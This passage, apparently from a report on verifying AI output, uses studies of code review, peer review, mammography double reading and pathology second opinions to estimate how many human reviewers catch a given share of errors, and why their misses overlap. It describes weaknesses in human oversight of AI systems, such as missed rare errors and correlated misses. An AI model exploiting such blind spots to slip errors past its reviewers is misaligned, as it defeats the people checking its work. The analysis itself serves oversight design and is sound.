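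Planted errors can also be harder to find than natural ones. Someone who tries to deceive an expert may hide a single flaw in otherwise excellent work, while an AI system that misunderstands a problem may leave several clues. Organisers can reduce the difference in either direction by reusing real errors. They can take a mistake in the system's output that earlier reviewers missed and that was discovered later, put it back into a corrected copy, and see whether a new reviewer finds it. This method still omits errors that nobody has found, so the measured catch rate is more likely to be too high than too low.

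The trial of discharge documents avoided the problem by comparing the AI drafts with the records that the doctors signed, which measures how well reviewers catch the system's own mistakes. This method requires someone to examine every draft thoroughly enough to find nearly all of its mistakes. That is feasible for a short summary of one hospital visit, but for a long proof it may take as much work as the review itself.

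### Telling reviewers what to look for

Braz and colleagues randomly divided their developers into four groups. The first had no special instructions, and its results appear above. The second received a definition of a security flaw and was asked to look for security issues. In this group, 61% caught the outdated password protection, compared with 21% in the first group, and 46% caught the passwords in the error log, compared with 3%.

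The paper describes developers who received security instructions as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but this is a ratio of odds. Each developer had two flaws to find. The 33 developers without instructions found eight flaws and missed 58, so their odds of finding one were 0.14 to 1. The 41 with instructions found 44 and missed 38, so their odds were 1.16 to 1, about eight times higher. The catch rate rose from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times, which is still a very large effect for one short instruction. For the outdated password protection alone, the instruction would reduce the number of independent reviewers needed for a 95% chance of catching it from 13 to four.

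The other two groups received the same instruction and a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, and the other had seven, all relevant to the code. Both included the questions that should have led the developers to the two flaws, but neither improved significantly on the instruction alone. With the long checklist, 46% of developers found one flaw and 57% found the other. With the short one, the rates were 46% and 68% (19 and 28 of 41 developers). Knowing where to look may not help much if the reviewer doesn't recognise the problem. Among the developers without instructions, the most common reason for missing the outdated method was a lack of knowledge or experience. The most common reason for missing the passwords in the log was concentrating on something else.

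Checklists and training have had equally modest effects on journal reviewers. Schroter and colleagues gave one group of reviewers face-to-face training and another a package to study at home, and found that reviewers caught only slightly more errors as a result. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. It also found that emailing reviewers reminders about reporting checklists probably has little or no effect on how complete the published papers are.

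Showing reviewers their own results may work better. Dissanayake and colleagues split their six tasks into two rounds and told participants after the first how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant received this feedback, however, so some or all of the improvement could have come from practice.

Because instructions can matter so much, reviewers in a test should receive the same ones they will have in real work. If the organisers tell them that security flaws have been planted, the test will measure how well people find such flaws when they know that some are there. Taking part in a study may also make people more careful, although Godlee and her co-authors found little sign of this. One of their five groups received the paper in the journal's usual way, without knowing about the trial, and the number of errors found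 did not differ significantly between groups.

### Time and length

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so this doesn't prove that slower readers catch more. The share of time they spent not typing is more informative. It was 62% on the tasks where they succeeded and 42% on those where they failed, which would fit with more reading and thinking.

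Extra time probably helps with some errors more than others. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, developers who spent longer on the review were significantly more likely to notice the passwords in the error log, but not significantly more likely to notice the outdated password protection. To find the logged passwords, a developer had to work out what the program would write to the log and when. Developers who noticed the outdated protection often said they already knew the method was unsafe, and a developer who doesn't know this won't learn it by rereading the code.

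Length matters because reviewers rarely get proportionally more time for longer documents. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who use AI to draft medical documents, reports that they verified an average of 70% of the content. If a reviewer catches 60% of the errors in the parts they check and none in the rest, checking 70% of the document lowers the catch rate to 42%. The loss will be smaller if they check the riskiest parts. It is unclear from the survey whether clinicians were doing this or had become complacent.

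A test on two-page extracts may therefore overstate how well the same reviewer will do with a hundred pages. The organisers can check this by giving some reviewers a full-length document with errors planted near the beginning and the end. They should also give reviewers the same deadline they will face in practice.

### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss something they seldom encounter. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and others have studied it by having volunteers search cluttered pictures, such as X-ray images of luggage, for a particular kind of object. When few of the pictures contain the object, volunteers miss it in a larger share of the pictures that do. One likely explanation is that people who nearly always find nothing stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report something.

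If the effect carries over from pictures to text and code, more reliable AI systems are harder to check. When a system improves from one wrong answer in four to one in 50, there are far fewer errors to find, but the reviewer will have seen dozens of correct answers in a row and may catch a smaller share of the errors. Clinicians in the survey who trusted AI tools more verified less of what the tools wrote, while those who had come across errors verified more.

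Dissanayake and colleagues found weak evidence that this kind of caution wears off quickly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task whose code had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only one of 11. But those 11 cases came from six people, and over the whole experiment participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. The experiment kept the proportion of faulty tasks constant, so it did not directly test the effect of making faults rarer.

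In most tests with planted errors, errors are much more common than in practice. About a quarter of the scores that Dong and colleagues used to measure detection were wrong, and two thirds of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks began with faulty code. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors than these tests suggest when they check a system that is usually right.

When errors are rarer, a smaller share of a reviewer's reports are correct, even if the catch rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same. Suppose a reviewer catches 44% of errors and wrongly reports 10% of sound items, like the experts who checked the video scores. If 250 of 1,000 items are wrong, the reviewer would report 110 real errors and 75 sound items, so most of the reports would be correct. If only 20 are wrong, the reviewer would report about nine real errors and 98 sound items. Only one report in 12 would be correct,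 and whoever follows them up may start to ignore them.

Planting errors at a realistic rate is the obvious solution, but it requires a lot of material. If one item in 50 contains an error, a test with 50 planted errors needs 2,500 items. Organisers who can't run a test that large can plant an occasional error in the reviewers' normal work over several months, and tell the reviewers about each one soon afterwards. This measures the catch rate under ordinary conditions, and the reminders may help keep reviewers alert. The organisers need to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before anybody uses the work.

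### Catch rates compared

The rates below are averages for one reviewer working alone. The tests differ too much in their errors and instructions to rank the professions.

| Source | Reviewers and material | Errors | Share caught by one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and co-authors | 221 journal reviewers, one medical paper | 8 planted weaknesses | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 journal reviewers, three medical papers | 9 planted major errors in each | 29% to 33% |
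| Braz and colleagues, no special instructions | 33 developers, 160 lines of code | 2 planted security flaws | 3% and 21% |
| Braz and colleagues, told to look for security issues | 41 developers, same code | Same 2 flaws | 46% and 61% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers, AI-written code | Planted silent defects, two per person | 39% (8% to 75% by task) |
| Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience, AI scores for videos | 26 planted wrong scores | 44%, with 10% false alarms |
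| PcMED Project | Doctors, AI-drafted replies to patients | Drafts with false statements or harmful omissions | About 33% |
| Yesil | Emergency doctors, 58 AI-drafted discharge documents | 22 unsupported additions by the AI model | 82% |
| Yesil | Same doctors and documents | 22 abbreviations that the model expanded wrongly | 27% |

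## Calculating how many reviewers are needed

The formula for statistically independent reviewers usually gives too small a panel, because real reviewers miss many of the same errors. Correcting it also requires measuring how often two reviewers miss the same error. For one Dutch set of breast scans, the formula gives three radiologists as the number needed for a 95% catch rate. Accounting for shared misses raises the estimate to about 20, and possibly no number of radiologists would be enough.

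### Why blinded reviewers miss the same errors

Similar training is one reason for shared misses, but reviewers with nothing in common would have them too, because some errors are harder to find than others. Take the earlier example in which half of the errors are easy, with a catch rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a catch rate of 10%. Two reviewers working separately each miss half of the errors on average, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. But both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the easy errors and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the hard ones, which averages 41%. An error that one reviewer misses is probably a hard one, so the other reviewer has probably missed it too.

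The general rule comes from software engineering. Engineers hoped to make critical software safer by asking several teams to write the same program separately, running all the versions together and using the majority's answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens when some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

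probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero when every input is equally hard and positive otherwise, so differences in difficulty always add joint failures. For reviewers, x is an error and θ(x) is the share of reviewers who would miss it. In the example, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, so the probability that two reviewers both miss an error is 0.5² + 0.16 = 0.41.

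The rule assumes that the programmers work separately, which is all that blinding can achieve. It also applies when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on about two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the majority's failure rate below one in a billion. With the spread of difficulty that they assumed for illustration, reaching that rate would take 17 versions. On any input where more than half of programmers would fail, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. A panel that accepts an error report from any one reviewer doesn't have that problem, but it can't catch an error that every reviewer would miss.

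### An experiment with 27 programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million simulated cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already undergone several million tests.

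Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then all involved programs from both universities, so teaching at one university can't explain them. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the student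 with the most experience of this type of software made several.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest this may be because compilers and tests catch most random slips but leave behind misconceptions that many people share. If so, AI output that has already passed automatic checks may contain an unusually high proportion of errors that more than one reviewer will miss.

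The experiment covered a single problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Supporters of the multi-version approach criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper claims only that the approach may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that the idea is attracting interest again because AI has made programs cheap to write.

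### Two radiologists and 99,013 mammograms

Breast screening provides direct evidence about reviewers. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 consecutive screening mammograms of women aged 50 to 75 in the southern Netherlands. Two radiologists from a team of 13 read each scan without knowing the other's verdict. The programme counted any one report, so a woman went for further tests if either radiologist found her scan suspicious. The researchers collected records for about two years to learn which women had cancer.

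The first reader found 616 cancers, and the second found 82 that the first had missed. Six more were found because the mammographer, who takes the scan, had marked it as suspicious and a supervising radiologist agreed. Another 162 were found between screenings. The first reader therefore caught 71% of the 866 total cancers and missed 250.

If the second reader had the same catch rate and the two readers' misses were independent, the second would have caught 71% of those 250 cancers, or about 178. The second reader actually caught 82, or 33%. Both readers missed 168 cancers, or 19% of the total, compared with the 8% expected if their misses were independent.

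A correlation puts the overlap on a scale from 0, for independence, to 1, for two readers who miss exactly the same cancers. If q is one reader's miss rate and j is the share of cancers that both miss, then

correlation = (j − q²) / (q × (1 − q))

The numerator is the excess of shared misses over what independence predicts, which is the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's rule. The denominator is the largest possible value of that excess. For the Dutch readers, q is 0.289 and j is 0.194, so the correlation is 0.111 / 0.205, or about 0.54. This assumes that the second reader's overall catch rate was also 71%, which is reasonable because both readers came from the same team.

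Differences in difficulty probably account for much of this correlation, but other causes may have contributed. Both radiologists could see the mammographer's opinion, which may have reassured them both. Coolen and colleagues also point out that radiologists might read differently without the "safety net" of a second reader. If each relied a little on the other, the first reader's 71% would understate what one radiologist could achieve alone.

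### The effective number of reviewers

The effective number of reviewers is how many independent reviewers would do as well as the actual panel. If m independent reviewers each miss a share q of the errors, they all miss a share q^m. Setting this equal to the share that the real panel missed and solving for m gives

effective number = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(single miss rate)

For the Dutch pair, this is ln 0.194 / ln 0.289, or about 1.3, so the second radiologist added about a third of what an independent one would have.

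Each extra reader adds less than the one before, because the cancers still left are increasingly the hard ones. Four readers would probably catch between 82% and 87% of cancers, according to the two models described below. Simply doubling the figure for two readers, who are worth 1.3 independent readers, would make four readers worth 2.6. That would overstate how many cancers they catch, since 2.4 independent readers are enough to catch 95%.

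Researchers who study votes or averages use a different formula, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), where n is the size of the panel. It also gives 1.3 for the Dutch pair, but the two formulas' results differ for larger panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used it to show that nine AI models judging the same items were worth only about two independent votes.

### Two models that fit the same results

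To choose a panel size, an organiser needs to know how many more cancers a third or a tenth radiologist would find. Estimating this from two radiologists' results requires an assumption about how cancers vary in how hard they are to detect.

One possibility is that difficulty varies smoothly, with every cancer having its own chance of being caught, anywhere between 0 and 1. A common choice is to let those chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves that two numbers, a and b, describe. Statisticians call the result the beta-binomial model. With an average catch rate p and a correlation r,

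a = p × (1/r − 1)

b = (1 − p) × (1/r − 1)

share missed by all n reviewers = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

The Dutch figures give a = 0.61 and b = 0.25. Each fraction in the last formula is the chance that the next reader misses a cancer that all the earlier readers have missed. It is 29% for the first reader, 67% for the second, 79% for the third and 97% for the twentieth. With independent readers, it would stay at 29%. The product of the fractions is the share of cancers that every reader misses, which first falls below 5% with 20 readers. A 95% catch rate would therefore take 20 readers, compared with three if the readers were independent. A 99% catch rate would take about 270, compared with four.

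Another possibility is that some cancers are invisible to every reader and the rest are all equally easy to see. If each reader found 82 cancers that the other missed, then each also found 534 of the other's 616, so the catch rate for visible cancers is 87%. Since each reader caught only 71% of all cancers, 82% of all cancers must be visible and the other 18%, about 155 cancers, invisible. Three readers would catch nearly all of the visible cancers, but no number of readers would catch more than 82% of the total.

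| Readers | Caught if readers are independent | Caught if difficulty varies smoothly | Caught if 18% are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 92% | 81% | 81% |
| 3 | 98% | 85% | 82% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 89% | 82% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 93% | 82% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 95% | 82% |

The real pair caught 81%, which rules out independence but fits both of the other models exactly. The two models' predictions first differ at the third reader, who would find about 36 more cancers if difficulty varies smoothly and about 11 if 18% of cancers are invisible. A study with three readers could therefore help to choose between them, but a study with two readers can't, however many scans it includes. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) shows that a record of which reviewers found which items can never rule out items that are invisible to all of them.

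The figure of 20 readers comes from extrapolating from two readers along a curve whose shape is assumed. Other smooth curves would pass through the same two points and give a different number. It is probably true that some of the cancers were impossible for anyone to see and that the rest varied widely in difficulty.

### Which cancers the readers could have caught

Some of the 162 cancers that appeared between screenings were not visible on the earlier scan, and a few may not have existed yet. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* (Duijm, van der Veer and colleagues, 2025) covers 901,133 examinations in the same part of the Netherlands between 1999 and 2019. Radiologists reviewed the last scan before each of 1,446 cancers that had appeared between screenings and judged that the original readers had missed 345 (24%). The other scans showed either nothing or signs too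 faint to justify a recall. Similar reviews found that 18% of such cancers in Wales and 22% in Italy had been missed, according to *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*.

If the 24% figure also applies to Coolen and colleagues' data, only about 39 of the 162 were real misses. The total then falls to 743, the first reader's catch rate rises to 83%, and the second reader catches 65% of what the first missed. The correlation drops to 0.22, and three readers are enough to catch 95%, even if difficulty varies smoothly.

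But the original total also leaves out cancers that both readers missed and that were found only at the next screening, two years later. Duijm and colleagues judged that 992 of the 4,711 cancers found at repeat screenings (21%) should have led to a recall at the previous screening. If the next round found about 700 cancers, as this one did, roughly 150 of them would count as misses. Adding those to the 743 lowers the first reader's catch rate to 69% and the second reader's share of the remainder to 30%. The smooth model then gives a little over 30 readers. These figures are rough and combine different years, but the number of readers needed ranges from three to more than 30 depending on which later cancers count.

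English data have the same problem. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) used two readers' separate verdicts on 315,395 previously screened women, 5,577 of whom turned out to have cancer. Of the women with cancer, both readers wanted to recall 2,564, only the first wanted to recall 211, only the second 338, and neither 2,464. The correlation between the readers' verdicts on these women is 0.80, far above the Dutch 0.54. However, 2,117 of the cancers were found only at the next screening, and many of those were probably not visible earlier.

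The overlap between the cancers that the two readers found depends much less on these choices. In England, each reader found about nine in ten of the cancers that the other did, close to the 87% implied by the Dutch figures. Statisticians can use such overlaps to estimate how many errors remain, a method called capture–recapture. Organisers who plant errors can count how many both reviewers missed.

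### Shared misses on subtle errors

One reader catches more than half of the cancers in a screening programme, so most of them are not subtle in the sense used here. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003) tested radiologists on harder ones. Nineteen Italian radiologists each read the scans of 120 women. Of these women, 31 had been told that their scan was clear but developed cancer within two years, and the other 89 had not developed cancer. On average, one radiologist caught 32% of the cancers.

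The researchers then combined the results of every possible pair of radiologists. The pairs caught 46% of the cancers on average, compared with the 54% expected if radiologists missed cancers independently, so the correlation is about 0.37. The correlation is lower than in the Dutch study, but so is the catch rate. If difficulty varies smoothly, catching 95% of these cancers would take roughly 200 radiologists, compared with eight under independence. The figure of 200 is little more than a guess because the test included only 31 cancers. A panel anywhere near that size would also recall almost every healthy woman, because one radiologist wanted to recall 17% of them and a pair 26%.

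Eleven of the cancers were clearly visible to experts who reviewed the scans later. Single radiologists caught 50% of these and pairs caught 65%, well short of the 75% expected if their misses were independent. The other 20 cancers showed only faint signs. Single radiologists caught 22% of these and pairs caught 36%, close to the 40% expected. But the radiologists also wanted to recall 17% of healthy women, which is hardly below 22%, so many of these catches may have been luck. Reviewers who flag items at random also have independent misses, so a low correlation is a good sign only if reviewers flag a much larger share of errors than of correct items.

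### Results from larger groups

Studies with more than two reviewers can test how quickly the benefit of adding reviewers fades. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, a website where doctors and medical students practise on cases taken from real patients. Each person worked alone and ranked possible diagnoses. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three.

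The researchers gave each diagnosis one point for every first place on a member's list, half a point for every second and a third of a point for every third. The three diagnoses with the most points formed the group's answer. In the table, both models with shared misses use only the results for one and two people, so their figures for five and nine are predictions.

| Group size | Actual accuracy | If members were independent | If difficulty varies smoothly | If some cases are impossible for everyone |
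|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | about 75% | 86% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | about 80% | 99% | 86% | 78% |
| 9 | 85.6% | over 99.9% | 91% | 78% |

The actual results fall between the two models. Accuracy kept rising beyond 78%, which would be the limit if some cases were impossible and the others equally easy. But it rose more slowly than the smooth model predicts, which suggests that an organiser who relies on that model may appoint too few people. The second person added 12.5 percentage points, while the next seven together added about 10.5.

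These figures come from pooling the doctors' ranked lists, so they don't show how often at least one doctor listed the right diagnosis. A correct diagnosis from one doctor can rank below a wrong one shared by several. If a correct diagnosis on any member's list had been enough, accuracy would have been at least as high for every group size, but somebody might have had to check up to 27 different diagnoses from a group of nine. Increasing the limit on the group's answer from one diagnosis to five raised the accuracy of groups of nine from 70.3% to 89.6%.

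An average can also hide cases where a larger group doesn't help. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, combined the diagnoses of British general practitioners by choosing the most common one. Accuracy rose with group size overall, but not for every patient. If most doctors would make the same wrong diagnosis, a larger group is more likely to choose it, as with Eckhardt and Lee's programs.

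In scientific peer review, by contrast, the small share of issues each reviewer catches matters more than reviewers' tendency to miss the same ones. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, analysed papers that two separate committees had reviewed for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. They found that 81% of the issues were each raised by a single reviewer. They estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that an unlimited supply of similar reviewers would eventually raise. At that rate, covering 95% of the issues would take 46 reviewers, even if they were independent. However, many of these issues are matters of opinion, and an AI model judged that the papers clearly refuted 18% of the criticisms that could be checked against them. An organiser looking for serious errors doesn't need to collect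 every possible comment.

### The price of another reader

In the Dutch programme, the second reader added 82 cancers and 530 false alarms, or about 6.5 false alarms per cancer, compared with 3.8 for the first reader. The cancers that only the second reader found tended to be less aggressive, and Coolen and colleagues note that some small, slow-growing tumours might never have harmed the patient. The errors that an extra reviewer catches may therefore be less important, on average, than those already caught.

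A screening examination cost €66 in 2014, and less than 10% of that paid for radiologists. If the two readers cost the same, one reading cost at most €3.30, so the second reader cost at most about €4,000 for each extra cancer found. A third reader would cost up to €9,000 per extra cancer if difficulty varies smoothly, or up to €30,000 if 18% of cancers are invisible. These figures exclude follow-up tests for women with false alarms.

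Reviewing a long proof or a safety analysis takes an expert hours or days, so adding another reviewer stops being worthwhile much sooner.

### Working out a panel size

The following procedure combines these calculations. The example uses invented figures for an organisation that wants experts to check safety analyses written by an AI system.

1. Plant errors of the kind that matters and ask at least three reviewers to check the same work separately, under the conditions they will face in practice. Record who catches what. Suppose there are 100 planted errors and each of three reviewers catches 40. All three catch 18 of the errors, exactly two catch 21, exactly one catches 24, and nobody catches the other 37.

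2. Work out the miss rate and the share that an average pair misses. One reviewer misses 60%. A pair misses the 37 errors that nobody caught, plus those that only the third reviewer caught, which is 24 / 3 = 8 on average. That makes 45%, compared with 36% under independence, and the correlation is 0.09 / 0.24, or about 0.38. With only 100 errors, this could easily be wrong by 0.1 or more in either direction.

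3. Calculate the panel size for independent reviewers and treat it as a minimum. At a catch rate of 40%, a 95% target takes six people.

4. Put the same figures into the two models with shared misses. If difficulty varies smoothly, the target takes 76 reviewers. If some errors are invisible to everyone, 36% of them are, and no panel can catch more than 64%. The test can't tell which is right, because the models predict that three reviewers will all miss 37 and 39 errors respectively. With five reviewers, the predictions would be 28 and 36, so testing two more people would help.

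5. Set an upper limit on what the next reviewer could add. Chang and Zhang prove that if reviewers are interchangeable, the next one will on average add no more than the number of errors that exactly one reviewer caught, divided by the number of reviewers so far. Here that is 24 / 3 = 8 errors in every 100. A specialist of a different kind could add more.

6. Compare the value of the next reviewer's catches with the cost. Suppose a real analysis contains about ten such errors, each one that gets through costs $3,000, and a reviewer costs $1,000, including the time other people spend checking false alarms. If difficulty varies smoothly, the fourth reviewer's extra catches are worth about $1,600, the fifth's $1,100 and the sixth's $840, so the organisation should stop at five and expect to catch 72% of the errors. If some errors are invisible, the third reviewer is worth about $1,700 and the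 fourth only $630, so it should stop at three and expect to catch 61%.

7. Start with the smaller panel and add reviewers one at a time, keeping a record of what each finds that the others missed. If a fourth reviewer keeps finding enough new errors to cover the cost, try a fifth.

The 95% target gave estimates of six reviewers, 76 reviewers and no achievable number, while comparing costs gave three or five. The cost comparison is more stable because a small test provides some evidence of what the next reviewer or two would find, whereas the 95% target can depend on what the seventieth would find. If the 72% catch rate from five reviewers is not safe enough, the organisation has to raise each reviewer's catch rate or make their misses less alike, since hiring more of the same people would achieve little.

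## Choosing which experts to use

An organiser with money to spend on a panel can add a reviewer, pay for a better one or bring in someone from another field. In a Dutch breast-screening study, two specialists found most of the extra cancers detected through second readings. In tests on skin biopsies, one specialist did better than three generalists, but with breast biopsies, three pathologists of any kind did better than one specialist.

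### Skill, number and variety

Suppose one expert catches 70% of the errors in a document, and the same fee would pay for three reviewers who catch 30% each. If the three miss errors independently, together they will catch 66%, slightly fewer than the expert. In practice the gap is likely to be wider. The Italian radiologists who read difficult mammograms had a catch rate of 32%, and the correlation between their misses was about 0.37. At that correlation, if difficulty varies smoothly, the three cheaper reviewers would catch only 51%, and it would take ten of them to match the expert.

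The three would win if they noticed different errors. If no two of them ever caught the same error, they would catch 90%. That is unlikely, but reviewers from different fields may overlap less than close colleagues do.

Variety among reviewers can matter more than their individual skill. Suppose an AI system's report on a new solvent contains 60 statistical errors and 40 chemical ones. The panel already has a statistician who catches 80% of the statistical errors and 10% of the chemical ones, for a total of 52 errors. The organiser can add one of two people. Within each type of error, what either person misses is independent of what the statistician misses.

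| Candidate | Statistical errors caught, out of 60 | Chemical errors caught, out of 40 | Total when working alone | New errors added to the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better statistician | 54 | 4 | 58 | about 14 |
| A chemist | 6 | 30 | 36 | about 28 |

The chemist catches far fewer errors overall than the second statistician but adds about twice as many new catches, because 36 of the 48 errors that the first statistician missed are chemical. A candidate's overall catch rate can therefore be misleading. A better measure is the share of the current panel's missed errors that the candidate catches, which is 30% for the second statistician and 59% for the chemist.

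### Adding radiologists and radiographers

*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) compared several kinds of panel on 106,093 Dutch mammograms from 2003 to 2006. Working alone, the eight radiologists caught 63.9% of cancers on average, with individuals ranging from 51.5% to 75.0%. Adding a second radiologist, who discussed any disagreement with the first, raised the average to 68.6%. The average pair therefore caught a smaller share of cancers than the best radiologist did alone, although that radiologist's figure comes from only 76 cancers, so some of the lead may be luck.

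Second readers found 37 cancers that the first reader had missed. Two of the eight radiologists, both breast specialists, found 25 of them while doing only 22% of the second readings. They found about 1.07 extra cancers per 1,000 second readings, seven times the rate of the other six radiologists (0.15). As first readers they were only a little better than average, with catch rates of 66% and 70%, so how well a reviewer does alone may be a poor guide to how much they would add as a second reader.

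It is unclear why the difference was so large. Discussion overturned only 10 of the 158 referrals that second readers alone had proposed, so the specialists did not simply win more arguments. Second readers could see the first verdict, though they tried not to look at it before deciding, and some may have deferred to it more than the specialists did. With only 37 cancers, chance could also have exaggerated the gap.

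Two radiographers, the technologists who take the scans, also read every mammogram and gave a joint verdict, which the radiologists did not see at first. If a single positive reading had been enough for a referral, adding the radiographers to one radiologist would have raised the catch rate to 75.2%. They would have added 87 cancers and 674 false alarms, or almost eight false alarms per cancer. Adding a second radiologist instead would have added 38 cancers and 120 false alarms, or about three per cancer.

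This doesn't mean radiographers are better at finding cancer, since there were two of them, they reported scans more readily, and they reached their verdict without seeing a radiologist's. But they noticed cancers that radiologists overlooked, and Duijm and colleagues suggest that a pair of radiographers could replace the second radiologist where radiologists are scarce.

In the screening programme, radiologists reviewed the 713 scans that only the radiographers had found suspicious, and referred 122 women, 36 of whom had cancer. This review avoided 563 false alarms, but the radiologists also rejected 28 scans from women whose cancers were found later, which was 44% of the cancers that only the radiographers had caught. An organiser who brings in reviewers with a different background, then lets the original experts overrule them, may lose much of what the new reviewers contribute.

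### Second opinions from pathologists

Two simulations directly compared the effects of reviewers' skill and number. Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions*, reused the diagnoses that 115 pathologists had made in the earlier test with 240 breast biopsies. They formed every possible trio of pathologists who had read the same slide. If the first two agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the third pathologist's diagnosis was added and the majority diagnosis counted, or the middle one if all three differed. Piepkorn and colleagues did the same with the skin biopsies.

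The table shows how often the final diagnosis differed from the reference. For breast biopsies, "specialist" means someone who reads at least ten a week. For skin, it means a dermatopathologist, who has formal training or certification in diagnosing skin samples.

| Who reads the biopsy | Wrong diagnoses, breast | Wrong diagnoses, skin |
|---|---|---|
| One pathologist of any kind | 24.7% | 47.9% |
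| Up to three of any kind | 18.1% | 44.8% |
| One non-specialist | 26.4% | 52.8% |
| Up to three non-specialists | – | 50.1% |
| One specialist | 21.5% | 40.5% |
| Up to three specialists | 14.3% | 36.7% |

On breast biopsies, up to three pathologists of any kind made fewer wrong diagnoses than one specialist. On skin biopsies, one specialist did better than three non-specialists by almost ten percentage points. Specialists led non-specialists by about five points on breast biopsies and 12 on skin biopsies, while extra opinions added about seven points on breast and only three on skin. Organisers can compare the specialists' lead with the gain from extra opinions among their own reviewers. In Barnett and colleagues' online cases, where a second opinion helped a great deal, groups of non-specialists outperformed individual specialists.

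Extra opinions did little for skin biopsies because the pathologists shared a tendency to choose too mild a diagnosis. When every case received a second opinion, the rate of overly serious diagnoses fell from 6.3% to 3.1%, but the rate of overly mild ones stayed at about 42%. A majority vote overrules unusual opinions, so it can't correct a mistake that most readers make. Specialists gave overly mild diagnoses in 34% of readings, compared with 47% for non-specialists. When a non-specialist read first and specialists gave the second and third opinions, 40.7% of diagnoses were wrong, which is no better than one specialist alone.

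The specialists' advantage varied by type of growth. They misdiagnosed 44% of thin invasive melanomas, compared with 66% for non-specialists. For thicker melanomas the rates were much closer, at 26% for specialists and 29% for non-specialists, and for harmless moles the specialists did slightly worse, at 10% compared with 7%. Some of their overall lead may also arise because three experienced pathologists set the reference diagnoses, and specialists may draw the boundaries between vague categories the way those three do.

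Both teams also tested which cases most need a second opinion. Most American laboratories require one for a new diagnosis of invasive breast cancer, but Elmore and colleagues found that this policy alone would reduce wrong diagnoses only from 24.7% to 23.9%, because pathologists already recognise invasive cancer. The rate would fall to 19.2% if laboratories got a second opinion whenever the first pathologist wanted one or local policy required it. That is most of the benefit of checking every case. In the skin study, pathologists wanted a second opinion on 43% of their readings, and checking only those would have provided roughly three quarters of the benefit.

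Reviewers' doubts can help an organiser decide where to use experts' time, but the programmers who missed silent defects in AI-written code were mostly confident in their work. For breast atypia, at least 34% of diagnoses were wrong under every one of the 12 strategies.

### When a panel beats its best member

If an organiser knows who the best reviewer is, a panel that decides by majority vote is worth its cost only if it is right more often than that person. Suppose three reviewers answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority will be right 78% of the time, more often than any one member. Now suppose that one is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, which gives the same average. The majority will be right 79% of the time, and the organiser would do better to ask the best reviewer alone, because the two weaker members can outvote that person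 when both are wrong.

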